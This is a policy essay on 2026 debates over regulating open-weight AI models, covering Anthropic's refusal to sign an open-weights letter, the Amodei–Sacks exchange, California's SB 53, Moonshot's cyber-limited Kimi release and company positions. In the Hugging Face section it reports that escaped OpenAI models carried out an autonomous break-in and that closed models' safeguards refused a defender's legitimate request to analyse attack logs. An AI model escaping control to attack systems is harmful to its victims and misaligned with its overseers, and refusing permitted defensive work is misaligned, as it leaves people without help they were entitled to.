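### Anthropic's reasons for refusing

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's statement that he agreed with much of it, including its points about access, customer control and targeted action on distillation. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

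His main example was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The signatories had argued from cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, and they did not mention biology. Each side could be right about its own field. The signatories had also been more cautious than Amodei implied, saying that openness "may" be one of the most important paths to safety.

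Amodei thought mandatory testing was "close to a consensus". That may be true of the closed companies, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have both proposed ways to test frontier models. But the letter is evidence against a consensus among open developers. More than 270 organisations signed it, and it discussed the risks of open weights without asking for mandatory tests.

### Amodei and Sacks in August

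In mid-August the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later wrote that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

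In a reply on X on 15 August, Amodei called it a "false choice" to say that society must either concentrate AI through regulation or distribute it widely. He compared good regulation to the courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. He argued that Anthropic's proposals slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and that the right rules could "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. He also welcomed reports that the government would test open models as they approached the frontier.

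He wrote, incorrectly, that California's SB 53 completely exempts any company with less than $500 million in revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that a smaller developer that passes the compute threshold must still publish a short transparency report. The burden is light, but a suspicious reader who checked the law would find the exemption weaker than he described.

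Sacks replied that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He expected long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided with Amodei on the false choice, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

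Sacks's objection is about who holds the power to decide, so raising the threshold would not answer it. Fewer models would need review, but the office would still exist and could lower the threshold later.

Amodei's "room" could also shrink by itself. He wants a government to be able to slow the best models without constraining the ones that are catching up. If open models were six months behind and the leaders slowed to half speed, the open models would catch up in twelve months. The slowdown would give them a real advantage until then, but the limits meant for the leaders would apply to them just as they became fully competitive. Neither man changed his position in the exchange.

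### Reflection AI's request

Nvidia-backed Reflection AI came closest to asking for conditional openness when it requested the capability-based exemptions that Lambert mentions. The Information also reported that open developers such as Reflection wanted looser rules because their models were less advanced than closed ones.

A company that makes that argument accepts capability as the right basis for regulation, so it does not reject every threshold. By the same reasoning, the exemption should end once open models catch up.

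Reflection's case is still weak evidence that the offer persuaded it. The company made that case on 9 June, seven weeks before Amodei's post, and it was trying to avoid a rule, so it had good reason to use the argument most likely to work. It had not yet launched a public model, and a capability exemption would not have hurt it at the time. In August the White House exempted open models without a capability condition, so Reflection never had to accept limits on models above a danger threshold. It also signed the July letter.

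The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* proposes that the administration keep the exemption but publish the categories of capability that would interest the federal government. A supporter of open weights is therefore asking for a clearer threshold, though "interest" could mean much less than a power to block a release.

### Support for SB 53

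SB 53 got a friendlier reception than SB 1047. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, told TechCrunch (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*) that it supported regulation balancing guardrails with innovation. It called SB 53 "a step in that direction", though it said parts could be better. Dean Ball, who had also criticised SB 1047, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices".

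Mozilla warned in its *Statement on SB 1047* (August 2024) that the bill might seriously harm the open-source ecosystem. A year later, the Assembly committee's summary of positions on SB 53 listed no open-source organisation among the opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and three trade associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic was the only AI developer the summary named as a supporter. Open developers might have been silent because they were content or because they had other priorities. The committee also warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

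Opposition softened, but the bill had changed more than its critics' positions. SB 53 never gave the state power to block a release. To answer critics, lawmakers also dropped its independent audits, raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the Attorney General's power to redefine by regulation which developers the bill covered, and instead asked a state department to make yearly recommendations to the Legislature. Andrew Ng had objected to a similar power in SB 1047, which let an unelected body change a threshold. The change suggests that legal limits on who can tighten a rule reduce opposition more than assurances about how advocates will use it.

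The trade associations had a different complaint, which ought to worry small open developers. They objected that SB 53 left out smaller companies with equally capable models, and wanted it to focus on "model risk, not developer size". Volokh described this behaviour, in which firms covered by a rule lobby to extend it to rivals it exempts.

### Moonshot's decision

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, its strongest open-weight model, in late October 2026 and announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company had removed cybersecurity material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

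On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the precautions and 33% for its predecessor, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model therefore kept about five-sixths of the gain it would have made without the precautions. Skilled users may also be able to restore some of the hacking ability that Moonshot removed.

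This release decision required a sacrifice from a leading open developer, so it is better evidence than any statement. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would push the frontier of cyber capability, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that relayed the Reuters report. Its limit therefore rises whenever the best closed models improve. A safety advocate who wants a fixed danger threshold would find that inadequate, because a model can be dangerous and still trail the frontier.

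Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. The week before, China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that automatically find software flaws. Moonshot filtered the data during training, so it must have done so before that draft appeared, but as a Beijing company it may have known what was coming. US agencies had also named Moonshot in their September advisory on distillation. Its decision shows that an open developer can voluntarily give up some capability while staying open, but it does not show a critic changing sides, because Moonshot was not a known opponent of danger thresholds.

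### The Hugging Face argument

Other events in 2026 gave critics new reasons to resist. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and first sent them to leading closed models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender studying real attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without any of the stolen passwords or attack data leaving its systems.

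According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Sacks used the episode within days to argue that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open source competition", and wrote that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. On 27 July Nvidia and more than 25 other founding members launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's escaped models, so a closed lab had caused the breach, and other closed models had then refused to help the victim.

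Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson from the episode, which it said was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. *When guardrails go wrong*, an article in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, likewise used the case to criticise excessive refusals but accepted that models should refuse some requests.

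The episode is a strong argument against a low threshold but a weak one against conditional openness. Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack logs, which takes less ability than planning the attack. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier on hacking, and a rule that allowed models of that strength would have left Hugging Face free to use it. Closed companies could also give verified defenders a version with fewer refusals. The disclosure does not show that Hugging Face needed a Chinese model in particular, because it does not cover whether an American open model could have done the job.

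Defenders rarely know in advance which model they will need, and a threshold set to stop attackers might exclude it.

Lambert's position has hardened too, at least on distillation, where he now wants the open-source community to concede nothing.

### Companies before and after

There is enough of a record to roughly compare five companies and organisations, but only the July 2026 entries are recent enough to be relevant to Amodei's offer.

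| Who | Earlier position | Later position | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | August 2024: warned that SB 1047 might do serious harm to open source | July 2026: among the first 25 signatories | None visible |
| Meta | 2024: opposed SB 1047 | September 2025: mild approval of SB 53; July 2026: signed the letter | Accepts disclosure rules |
| Nvidia | August 2025: accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" | July 2026: accepted that open models can be misused, and launched an alliance to defend them | Softer tone, similar policy |
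| OpenAI | March 2025: suggested banning some Chinese models | July 2026: signed the letter | Towards open weights |
| Google | No clear earlier position on this question | July 2026: signed the letter | Unclear |

None of the five went from rejecting a danger threshold for releases to accepting one. Nvidia's 2025 accusation, which Fortune (2025) reported, was also a response to Amodei's support for export controls on its chips, so it wasn't only about open models. Nvidia's 2026 statement that the risks "must be managed wherever advanced AI is deployed" is compatible with a rule for all models, but the company used it to argue that open models don't deserve special treatment.

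### Commercial interest and fear of regulation

Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position on open weights. Chip sellers such as Nvidia benefit when there are more models, and companies that build on other people's models want cheap ones. The president of Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. He also feared that a ban would set "an awful precedent".

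Self-interest does not predict every company's position. Google and OpenAI sell mainly closed models and still signed. Officials had delayed GPT-5.6 weeks earlier, and Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared government control over which models companies may offer. Both companies also publish some open models. With enough such explanations, though, any position can look self-interested, and the theory can no longer predict which companies might change their minds.

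A better check is whether a company ever supports something that hurts it. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models passes, but his request for a crackdown on distillation does not. Moonshot gave up some hacking ability. The organisations that signed the letter asked for government help with computing and shared data, and accepted no new duty on their own releases. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, more harshly accuses several open-source AI organisations of strategically using talk of democratisation and innovation to win exemptions from regulation. The paper predates the letter, and commercial motives do not make the letter's arguments about defence and competition wrong.

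Fear of regulation better explains the summer of 2026. Officials had forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, and developers told The Information that they had been hurt by building on a closed model that then became unavailable. The same officials were considering limits on Chinese open models. A company that had just seen how officials used their existing authority might oppose any new authority, however generous the threshold.

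### Individual developers and researchers

An organisation's signature does not show what its staff think. On 28 July, four days after the letter, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it while their companies were backing open weights. Someone could support both the petition and open weights, since the petition was about automated AI research at the frontier, not the release of weights.

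Independent supporters of open models often accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but reject the proposed remedy. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes seriously the prospect that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he thinks safety advocates have barely examined their instinct to centralise access, which lets a few companies decide who may work at the frontier. He is not disinterested either, because he co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter.

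Lambert wrote in July that frontier capabilities in open models were a far more real problem than distillation and needed the right policy. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models. Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. The two disagree sharply about Anthropic's motives but agree that effective controls must be global. Lambert sees this as a reason for the United States not to act alone, whereas Amodei wants American testing to begin.

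The clearest shift by a researcher came before the offer. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would hurt open-source development. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, she, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. According to the California State Senate, the report promoted a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any particular law. Li went from opposing one bill to helping design the principles for its successor, but she had never opposed all regulation, and the successor was far milder.

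These few prominent people are unlikely to represent the thousands who build or adapt open models. No known survey has asked those developers whether they would accept a danger threshold, let alone asked the same people before and after an offer like Amodei's. Download figures don't show developers' views either, because people use open models for their price and convenience whatever they think of the rules.

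A useful survey would name a specific threshold, such as matching a reference model's performance on a pathogen test. It could randomly vary whether respondents are told that Anthropic or an open developer proposed the threshold, and whether a court could stop officials from lowering it. Safety advocates would have a reputation problem if the proposer's name mattered most, but if the court mattered more, better drafting could win over some developers who will never trust Anthropic.
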